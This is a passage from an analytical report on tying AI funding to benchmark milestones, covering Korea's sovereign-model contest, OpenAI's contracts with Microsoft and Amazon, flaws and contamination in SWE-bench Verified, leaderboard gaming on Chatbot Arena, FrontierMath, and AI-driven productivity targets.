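The ministry replied that the project had always been about practical use as well as performance. After the first evaluation, it had raised the points experts could give for usability from 10 to 15. It said the companies had agreed to the criteria and that it had announced them publicly. Rivals supported this account, and one said the four teams had settled the criteria together over several meetings, so Motif must have known them.

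That answers the charge that the ministry changed the rules to get rid of Motif, but it doesn't explain why the experts ranked Motif last. Another rival welcomed the publication of the scores but complained that outsiders couldn't tell how the ministry had picked the experts or what the experts had based their scores on. Motif wanted the experts named as well. One competitor thought this unrealistic, because named experts could not judge again and Korea has so few qualified people that the organisers had considered professors from abroad.

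The ministry had said that its review would focus on whether the procedure had been improper. A review of procedure can't show whether the experts' marks were sound. On 10 September the agency that runs the contest told Motif that it had rejected the objection. The agency reportedly gave no reasons in its letter, and the ministry promised to explain them to Motif separately (김, 2026, *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*).

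### Did mixing scores with judgement reduce gaming?

The composite score gave teams much less reason to game the index. If the ministry had ranked the teams by the index alone, Motif would have come first and LG last. But each extra point on the index added only a quarter of a point to the total, so Motif would have needed about 13 more index points to catch LG. Lee Seung-hyun argued that if only the index had counted, every team would have worked on nothing else from the next round on, and the state would have been paying to improve Korea's position on a private American company's leaderboard.

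Benchmarks carried a quarter of the points, which was still enough to attract a company that sells better benchmark results. The three surviving teams were so close that three or four points on the index could have changed their order. The third stage eliminates one of them, so tuning for the index could well be worthwhile again. The evidence shows only that gaming the index would have gained the teams less, and nobody has shown that they did less of it.

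Teams can also influence the other parts of the score. Fifteen of the experts' 35 points were for expected impact, which a team can raise by writing a better plan or announcing a partnership before the evaluation. The experts praised Upstage for connecting its model to the web portal Daum and for working with a Korean chip maker, and LG for its links with international organisations. These may be real achievements and are close to what the ministry wants, but they are harder to verify than a test result.

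Mixing benchmarks with other measures therefore shifted much of the dispute from the test to the judges. The losing team had just won the most visible part of the test but, as with SPRIND's jury, could not check the verdict of the ten unnamed experts. One of Motif's rivals warned that simply giving benchmarks less weight would make things worse, because the experts' unexplained marks would then count for more.

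Several specialists suggest making the judgement easier to repeat. In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026), Lee Seung-hyun proposes measuring usability by response times, running costs and how well a model works with other software. Park Seung-hee, an executive at a Korean information company, wants the organisers to record which version of the model and which surrounding system the users tried, so that someone can repeat the test.

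### A target that depends on other companies

The goal of 95 percent of the leading models' performance rises as those models improve, so it allows for general progress, as ARIA's forecasts were meant to. But how close a team comes to the goal depends on the test. On an easy test where the leader gets 94 percent, a team with 90 percent has reached 96 percent of the leader's performance. On a hard new test the same two models might get 40 and 20 percent, which would put the team at half. The Korean teams' models had not become worse between January and August, but their average benchmark score fell from about 30 of 40 points to 22.5 after the ministry brought in the harder index and Motif replaced the two eliminated teams.

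It is also unclear which leading model sets the target. In August the top three models on the index scored 63, 62 and 61. Money Today reported that a Korean model would have needed more than 57 to meet the goal, but 95 percent of the top score is almost 60. Motif's 47.4 was about 75 percent of the top score and LG's 31 about half, so no team was close to either threshold.

A team whose target is a percentage of the leader's score can also improve yet fall further behind. If it goes from 40 to 50 points while the leader goes from 50 to 70, it drops from 80 to 71 percent of the leader's score. A funder who paid only for reaching 95 percent would pay nothing for this progress, and the team could not have known at the start what score it would need.

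The Korean ministry avoided this problem by ranking the teams against each other instead of using 95 percent as a pass mark. Three teams therefore advanced, although all had missed the goal by a wide margin. Ranking keeps a contest going when a target turns out to be too hard, but the state also keeps paying even if every team falls further behind.

The shortfall also made the government doubt the project's design. On the day of Motif's objection, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon questioned whether an evaluation system set up a year and a half earlier was still valid when AI changes every three to six months. An official said the field had turned to agents, difficult reasoning and coding while the second evaluation was under way. 서 (2026) reports in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용* that the ministry would agree on a "moving target" with the companies for the third evaluation.

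Changing the test makes it harder to tune for, which is partly why Artificial Analysis regularly changes its index. But if the ministry explains changes only afterwards, as Lee Seung-hyun says it did in the second evaluation, losing teams can suspect that it adjusted the criteria to favor another team. Agreeing on the changes with the teams beforehand reduces that suspicion, but it lets them help choose the test that will decide their funding.

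### The final stage and a much larger project

In late September, Bae promised that the final evaluation would go ahead, in response to reports that the ministry might cancel it. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage are competing for two places. Officials had planned to choose the finalists by the end of 2026, but in October the ministry expected to choose them in February 2027, according to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

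The two finalists are due to receive 1,000 processors each throughout 2027. The government has also announced a separate project, starting in March 2027, to build a model that can compete with the best Chinese open models. It has set aside 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), of which 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin processors and the rest is for training data. The state will take shares in the venture, private companies must match its money, and the ministry will choose the main participants from applications. The finalists can join the new project or stay with the original one, which will now concentrate on models for particular industries.

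Ryu said the ministry had asked the competing companies whether more processors and more competition would be enough to reach the frontier. They answered that it would take a pooled effort like the new project. Splitting a limited supply of processors among rivals had produced several mid-sized models, and better scoring would not have changed that. The independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon did not accept the explanation that AI had advanced elsewhere, since American and Chinese AI had been advancing just as steadily when the project began. "What was lacking was our strategy," he wrote.

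The new project also aims at a frontier that keeps moving. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out that the first project had also set out to build a frontier model, as the term was understood in 2025, and urged the government to define the new project's goal and timeline. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubted whether the first project would still be needed if the second succeeds, since companies and public bodies would probably prefer the stronger model. The first project's winners, chosen through three rounds of evaluation, might then have models that few people want to use.

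## OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Amazon

No benchmark pass mark has come to light in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Amazon, which are among the largest private deals in AI, although important terms of both remain secret. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to buy $15 billion of OpenAI's shares and promised another $35 billion, which it could have to pay if a secret milestone is met. Microsoft, OpenAI's first big corporate backer, had rights to OpenAI's technology that were to end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work.

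### The clause that would have ended Microsoft's rights

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In July 2019, when Microsoft first invested, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once AGI arrived (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI said its nonprofit board would decide when AGI had arrived.

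Most milestones release money to the developer, but this one would have taken rights away from the investor. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare success early, and Microsoft had a reason to deny it. The charter's wording left plenty of room for dispute. Suppose a system outperforms people in 60 percent of occupations, which together pay only 40 percent of all wages. It does "most" valuable work by number of occupations but not by wages.

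A later agreement with Microsoft, signed in 2023, reportedly replaced this with a sum of money. According to documents OpenAI gave to investors, which The Information described in December 2024, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. (OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time.) This is an odd definition of intelligence, but it was a sensible protection for Microsoft, whose rights would not end until the technology could generate enough profit to pay those investors everything they were owed.

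Even the profit definition was open to dispute, because it required the ability to generate the profits, not the profits themselves. If OpenAI's systems were earning $10 billion a year, someone would have to judge whether they could keep doing so for ten years while competitors improved.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Until the panel did so, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, outside developers could reach OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and OpenAI would continue to share its revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its licence to models and products would run through 2032, even if AGI came sooner.

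The agreement therefore depended less on AGI, and OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own. OpenAI still controlled the timing, because the panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. The companies did not announce who would choose the experts or what evidence they would see.

On 27 February 2026, the day of the Amazon deal, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later they signed an amendment that made both irrelevant. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032 but lose exclusivity, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud company. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison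 and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

OpenAI never declared AGI under the contract, so the panel never had a case to decide. Fixed dates and a cap on payments have now replaced the clause. Both companies can plan around a fixed date, and OpenAI gave predictability as a main reason for the change.

### Amazon's two payments

Amazon had to buy $15 billion of OpenAI shares on 31 March 2026, subject to the usual closing conditions. It could buy another $35 billion at any time, and two events could force it to, according to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the contract for the second purchase, sets out the timing in each case.

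| Route to the $35 billion | Who starts it | When Amazon pays |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary purchase of all or some of the shares | Amazon | On the sixth business day after it notifies OpenAI |
| "Mandatory Funding Event" | OpenAI, by giving notice that the event has happened | Five business days after it receives the notice |
| Stock market listing in the US | OpenAI, by giving notice that it plans to list | Four weeks after the notice or five business days after the public filing, whichever is later |

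Amazon's obligation would end on 31 December 2028 if it had not paid by then, or earlier if a separate collaboration agreement between the companies ended. Amazon also did not have to buy while OpenAI was bankrupt or had agreed to sell itself, or if certain other conditions, omitted from the published copy, were not met.

The published copy also omits the definition of the Mandatory Funding Event. Under the published clauses, OpenAI would report its own success. None of them requires an outsider to check the report, though the omitted definition might. If Amazon disputed the report, the case would go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, where a judge would decide without a jury and could order Amazon to buy the shares.

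### Was the secret milestone AGI?

Shortly before the deal, while the terms were still being negotiated, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. It cited three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. In April, after the signing, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) described the alternative to going public as a "technological milestone". Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) notes that the Financial Times also named AGI.

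The filings neither confirm nor rule this out, because they mention only "specified milestones", which could include a test score, a product, a revenue figure or AGI. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire, a technology news site, took this to mean that the Amazon contract had no AGI clause. The remark is weak evidence for that, because Altman was talking about deals that stop at AGI, as Microsoft's rights would have, whereas the reported Amazon clause would have started a payment.

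If the reports are right, a Delaware judge might have had to rule on whether a company had built AGI, with $35 billion at stake. The parties may have written a precise definition to prevent that, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

### Amazon paid anyway

Amazon has since paid in full. It invested $13.7 billion of the remaining sum in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to a filing on 31 July 2026 reported in PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not say why it had paid. Lee (2026), in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*, puts Amazon's stake in OpenAI at about 5 percent.

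Neither trigger had occurred, according to a Financial Times report summarised by 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. People familiar with the matter said that Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. Until then, Microsoft had nearly exclusive control over OpenAI's cloud business and had considered legal action over the Amazon deal.

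The way Amazon paid fits this account. A trigger would normally have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, but it could buy some voluntarily and wait to buy the rest. So at least the $13.7 billion purchase appears to have been voluntary.

Amazon seems to have cared most about whether it could do business with OpenAI. Along with the investment, OpenAI had agreed to expand its contract with Amazon's cloud division by $100 billion over eight years and to use large numbers of Amazon's AI chips. A legal dispute with Microsoft threatened that income, and improving OpenAI's models would not have removed the threat.

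### When a forced purchase matters

An investment tranche differs from a grant because the developer gives something in return. The number of shares in Amazon's contract implies a fixed price of about $688 per share for both payments. OpenAI's gain from forcing the second payment would therefore depend on how the value of its shares changes before then.

| Change in the value of the shares | Value of the shares Amazon gets for $35 billion | Who gains from the fixed price |
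|---|---|---|
| Up 30 percent | $45.5 billion | Amazon, by $10.5 billion |
| None | $35 billion | Neither |
| Down 30 percent | $24.5 billion | OpenAI, by $10.5 billion |

If OpenAI's shares rise, Amazon has a good reason to buy them without any milestone. A milestone that forces Amazon to buy matters most when the business is going badly and the shares have fallen, because Amazon would rather keep its money and OpenAI would probably be short of other investors. OpenAI would then be most eager to announce that it had reached the milestone, and Amazon would be most eager to dispute it. If the milestone were a benchmark score, OpenAI would also be most tempted at that point to tune a model to the test.

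The conditions also made the funding round look firmer than it was. OpenAI announced $110 billion in February and had raised the total to $122 billion by the time the round closed. More than a quarter of that total was money Amazon did not yet have to pay.

### Test scores, financial results and panels

Each kind of trigger gives somebody a way to influence the outcome.

| Trigger | Who can influence it | How the parties can settle a dispute | What it misses |
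|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | The developer, through its training data and the software around the model | Someone runs the test again, if the contract fixes the version and set-up | Abilities outside the test, running costs, demand from customers |
| Financial result | The developer, through prices, spending and timing; investors who are also its suppliers or customers | Auditors check the accounts, and a court interprets the contract | Abilities that do not yet earn money, harm to people outside the deal |
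| Panel's verdict | Whoever picks the experts and the evidence they see | The contract can make the verdict final or allow an appeal to a court | Whatever the experts overlook or cannot test |

A financial result is harder to fake than a test score, since lying about it can be a crime, but there are many legal ways to change it. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the prices of two of its models. A price cut can raise or lower profits without changing how capable the models are. Under the reported profit definition, Microsoft could also have influenced the result, because it sold OpenAI computing power. Higher cloud prices would have reduced OpenAI's profits and delayed the loss of Microsoft's rights.

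It is almost always clear whether a company has listed on the stock market. OpenAI chooses when to try, but it must publish detailed accounts and find buyers for its shares. But a listing also depends on market conditions. OpenAI could make great technical progress in a year when investors don't want technology shares, or list successfully in a boom after little progress. This may be acceptable to Amazon, because a listing would let it sell its OpenAI shares on the market, which it wants anyway.

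Unlike a score or a profit target, a panel can consider evidence that nobody foresaw when the contract was written. For example, it could notice that a model passes every exam but cannot do an ordinary office job. But the losing side cannot easily check the panel's verdict, as Motif found with the unnamed experts in South Korea. In Microsoft's case, the members would also have faced unusual pressure, because most people qualified to judge whether a system is AGI either work for an AI company, invest in one or hope for funding from one.

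### Why investors might avoid a pass mark

The two sides can agree on what a benchmark score means, which gives it a clear advantage over AGI as a funding milestone. Investors still had good reasons to avoid using benchmark scores.

Benchmarks become obsolete much faster than these contracts end. Amazon's commitment could run for almost three years, and the Microsoft clause lasted, in various forms, for almost seven. On ARC-AGI-3, which appeared a month after Amazon signed, the best commercial models went from under 1 percent to over 60 percent in six months. A pass mark that looked extremely ambitious at the signing could have forced a payment seven months later. The parties could agree to update the test, but they would have to negotiate each change, and one side would want an easier test than the other.

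Large investors also have better information than a funder who sees only a final score. Amazon sells OpenAI's models to its own customers and can see whether they pay for them. It could watch those sales and buy shares when it chose, so it had little need for a test to decide when to invest. Basing payment on later use would likewise rely on what users do instead of a test score. A research agency usually has no product to sell and no shares that could gain value, so it depends more on measurements.

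A pass mark would have helped OpenAI more than Amazon. OpenAI could have claimed the money regardless of Amazon's opinion, while Amazon might have had to pay for a score with no commercial value. The listing trigger protected OpenAI in a similar way, with less risk to Amazon.

Investors can also pay in instalments on fixed dates, without any test. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that SoftBank and Nvidia each planned to put $30 billion into the same round in three instalments over the year, but did not say whether the instalments had other conditions. A developer cannot game an instalment that depends only on a date, but the investor must pay it even if the developer has made no progress since the last one.

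## Coding and chat leaderboards: does a higher score mean more useful work?

Amazon could watch paying customers, but a funder that cannot do so has to rely on tests. Researchers have examined two of the best-known tests unusually closely: SWE-bench Verified, which measures whether a model can fix software, and Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes.

### From a bug report to a score

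The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source software projects written in Python. Users report faults or request features in messages called issues. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project. Each task is based on a real issue that a programmer has already fixed.

The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. Two sets of unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour, then run on the result. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second checks that the rest of the project still works. The model isn't given the tests, and a task is solved only if the change passes all of them. The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

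OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up subset of an older benchmark, SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. It stopped reporting scores on them in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these tasks. The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the issue description. For example, one test checks for a function named "get_annotation", so a correct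 repair that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for fixes beyond those described in the issue. In one task, the issue describes a single error in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three issues at once and the tests cover all three.

About 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are faulty. If the tasks outside the audit are sound, a model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84 percent. A funder who set the pass mark at 90 percent would mostly be asking for models that could guess or remember details they hadn't been given.

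Models could reproduce the fixes through contamination, since the issues and fixes are public and developers train their models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced a setting by that name.

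OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions, and Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. The prompting model had the answers and might have leaked them, so a separate model checked the strongest cases for this. The results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but don't measure how much this raised their scores. OpenAI also found evidence that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen.

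All of this can happen without cheating. OpenAI had an interest in retiring the benchmark, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But OpenAI reported the same contamination in its own model, and the research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited it and withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks were broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes were probably easy, because human reviewers found that the tests for 9.4 percent of the benchmark checked too little and could pass an incomplete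 repair. Such tests raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, and a funder has no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Even a sound set of unit tests checks only whether code works. Maintainers also want readable code that follows the project's conventions. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the tasks, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. The changes came from five models, the newest being Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

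The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68 percent of them, although the projects had merged them all. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50 percent. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points lower than the unit-test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Many of the rejected changes were badly written, while others did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the project.

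Results from successive models show how paying by score could go wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 tasks and its successor Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the share of tasks with a change the maintainers would merge hardly rose. A funder paying by the point would have got very little extra usable code for the extra money. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed the tests on only three more tasks than Opus 4, but METR found that its code was better written. Over the whole period, the test score and the share of mergeable changes both rose, so the score did follow usefulness.

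The models had one attempt each, whereas a programmer would normally get comments from the maintainer and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and does not present the gap as a limit on what models can do. Much stronger models have come out since, so the gap may have changed. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, but its results are evidence against the claim that a model with a score of 60 percent would resolve 60 percent of a project's issues.

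### Rating chatbots by votes

Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, has no answer key. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank sports teams. On the scale familiar from chess,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

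A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 percent of the votes between them, and one with a 10-point lead should win about 51 percent. The site chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes. Beating a strong model therefore raises a rating more than beating a weak one, and the site can rank two models that have never been compared directly.

This design makes contamination less of a problem, because users keep asking new questions. But votes measure which answer people like, and voters may like a friendly, confident answer without checking whether it is right.

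Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. An experimental version of one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place on the leaderboard, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but Meta had optimised it for conversation and had released a different version to the public. AINews reported that when the leaderboard site tested the public version, it ranked below several older rivals, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The site said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was customised.

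Meta gamed the benchmark, though perhaps without cheating. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental". But Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, told the Financial Times when he left the company that the results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). A funder who paid for second place could have received a model that ranked far lower.

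### Picking the best of 27

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions Meta tested. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million votes and found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. A company could test many versions privately, release the one with the best rating and withhold the other results.

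Testing several models and keeping the best result can raise a rating in two ways, and the first is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied in *Our response* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose which result to keep benefits from noise. Each rating had a margin of about 20 points either way. If a company tested 27 identical models with margins of that size, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high.

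The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent simulation results, with a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions but only about 50 from testing twenty. Arena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. It estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new users vote on the released model. An 11-point lead means fewer than two extra wins per hundred votes, but it can still raise a model's rank when scores are close.

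The second way is to find the version that voters like best. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, both strong on the company's internal tests, and the versions received ratings of 1,097 and 1,059. Some of that gap may be noise too, but more votes would not erase a real difference in appeal. Arena considers testing several versions a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. It does help if the funder wants a chatbot that people enjoy using, but a version can win votes through its tone or layout without being better at the funder's task.

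A training experiment points to the same risk. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of data from the site and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the site, with an AI model as judge. As the share of site data rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little improvement on other tasks. Arena replied that results from a fixed test with an AI judge can't show with certainty how people would vote. ArenaHard scores and human votes have a 98.6 percent correlation across models, but that correlation might not hold when models are trained to do well on one of them.

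Both sides had a stake in the argument. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers wanted LMArena to cap the number of private versions a company can test and to publish every score. LMArena's rules of May 2025 still allow private testing of several versions, but if a company has tested more than ten at once, the site marks the rating as provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes. The fresh votes reduce the effect of luck, but they don't stop a company from choosing the version that suits voters' tastes. Willison had complained that the site's first reply did not address this incentive.

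### How well do benchmarks in general fit their purpose?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, examined how well benchmark makers had established it. The team searched the proceedings of six leading conferences and selected 445 papers that presented a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts answered a fixed list of questions about how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored answers and justified its conclusions.

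Almost every paper had at least one weakness. About 78 percent defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a lead was real or due to chance. About 53 percent offered some evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 31 percent compared it with a more realistic setting.

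The reviewers had to use judgement, and when two of them coded the same paper their agreement was only moderate. They examined only what the papers reported, so a benchmark may be good even if its paper gives no evidence of validity. But a funder needs that evidence before it pays, and nobody has checked most benchmarks the way METR checked SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark is better than most by these standards, because its tasks come from real projects, yet its scores were still much higher than the maintainers' verdicts justified.

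### When a developer owns the test

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which its o3 model scored 25 percent. The benchmark was meant to avoid contamination by keeping its problems private, but Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the questions and solutions for all but 50. Epoch AI was still completing those 50, a holdout set, when it published the explanation, and OpenAI would get only the questions for them.

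Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, and did not get it until shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch AI later admitted it should have insisted on being open with them. The safeguard against training on the problems was a verbal agreement, according to Epoch AI's statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

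There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, and the score may have been legitimate. But outsiders could not verify this, and OpenAI's competitors did not have the same access. The holdout set helps, but it is weaker than a sealed test because a developer that has the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them.

FrontierMath also turned out to contain many errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42 percent of the set (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). A pass mark set for the first version would have meant something different on the second, so a contract would have needed a rule for what happens when a test's owner corrects it.

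### An order to double output

Besides benchmark scores, a funder could base payments on how much work people produce with AI, and one company's experience suggests that such a target can remain reliable. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month, which anyone could inflate by splitting one change into two.

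He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied the records of 802 developers there. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer went from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. They looked for signs of gaming and found little:

| If developers had gamed the target | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Output would have jumped soon after the order | It rose mainly as each developer started using AI and then used it more |
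| Pull requests would have become smaller | The median size grew from 35 to 61 lines |
| Routine changes would have grown fastest | New features and bug fixes grew faster than the total |

Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. Developers did not revert a larger share of changes, which is some evidence that quality did not fall.

Much of the burden fell on reviewers, whose workload doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review took over much of the work. Less human review also weakens the evidence on quality, because developers revert a bad change only after somebody notices the problem. The target counted merged changes and did not measure reviewers' workload or the decline in human review.

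It is less clear how much of the doubling came from AI. He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with coworkers who did not in the same months, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. Both groups shared the rest of the increase, which AI may or may not have caused. A funder who had promised to pay if AI doubled output would have had to decide which figure to use.

Gaming was probably less attractive here than it would be under a funding milestone, for three reasons. The company set one target for the whole organisation, so a single developer gained little by padding the count. It had also bought AI tools without limits on use, which gave people an honest way to reach the target. And anyone who checked its detailed records would have seen split changes.

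### More code, few extra releases

The company's records end when a change is added to the code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work past that point, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier.

| Measure | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
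|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. The comparison is slightly unfair to the newest tools, autonomous agents. They raised the increase in commits from 140 to 180 percent, but the researchers did not calculate their effect on releases because, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, such agents cannot release software themselves. Even compared with 140 percent, the rise in releases is small. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They also found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but no increase in the total use of new apps.

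The two studies agree more closely than it appears from their headline numbers. Pull requests rose 2.1 times at the company and 2.5 times on GitHub, and human review became a bottleneck in both cases. It is unclear whether the company's own software followed the same pattern further along, because Demirer and colleagues did not cover software that firms build for business customers or for themselves.

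Two studies differ on whether better models help people get more done. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains followed the timing of major model launches, which suggests that they do. A study by He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of three launches, although two of those models had been hailed as large advances. Their test was weak because few developers at the company they studied were still working without AI by then.

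### Which payments can such scores support?

Scores like these can support dropping the weakest systems from a competition. In METR's sample, the oldest model passed the tests on 30 of 95 tasks and the newest on 63, a gap too large to be due to chance. The maintainers would also have merged more of the newer model's changes. If one organisation runs every system in the same set-up, a difference of that size is good evidence that one system is better, especially on tasks written after the models finished training.

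Leaderboard scores are not reliable enough to justify a large payment that depends on a few points. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a score of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way from chance alone, and 16 percent of the tasks are faulty. A funder choosing between systems that score 78 and 80 percent would do better to have its own programmers review both systems' work on its recent issues.

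Funders also cannot use a score to set the price of useful work. A government department that expected a model that scored 60 percent to fix 60 percent of its bug backlog would probably have to rewrite or reject many of the changes. Votes on Chatbot Arena are reasonable evidence for a funder who wants a pleasant public chatbot, provided the funder receives the version that users voted on. They are poor evidence that a chatbot gives sound legal advice.

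Counts of finished work come closer to what a funder wants, provided the funder counts at the right stage. A company short of programmers may be happy to pay for more merged changes and the extra reviewing they require. A funder who wants new software that people use should pay for use, because paying per line of code would have raised the total payment seventeenfold while releases rose by less than a third.

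## Safety scores as conditions for payment

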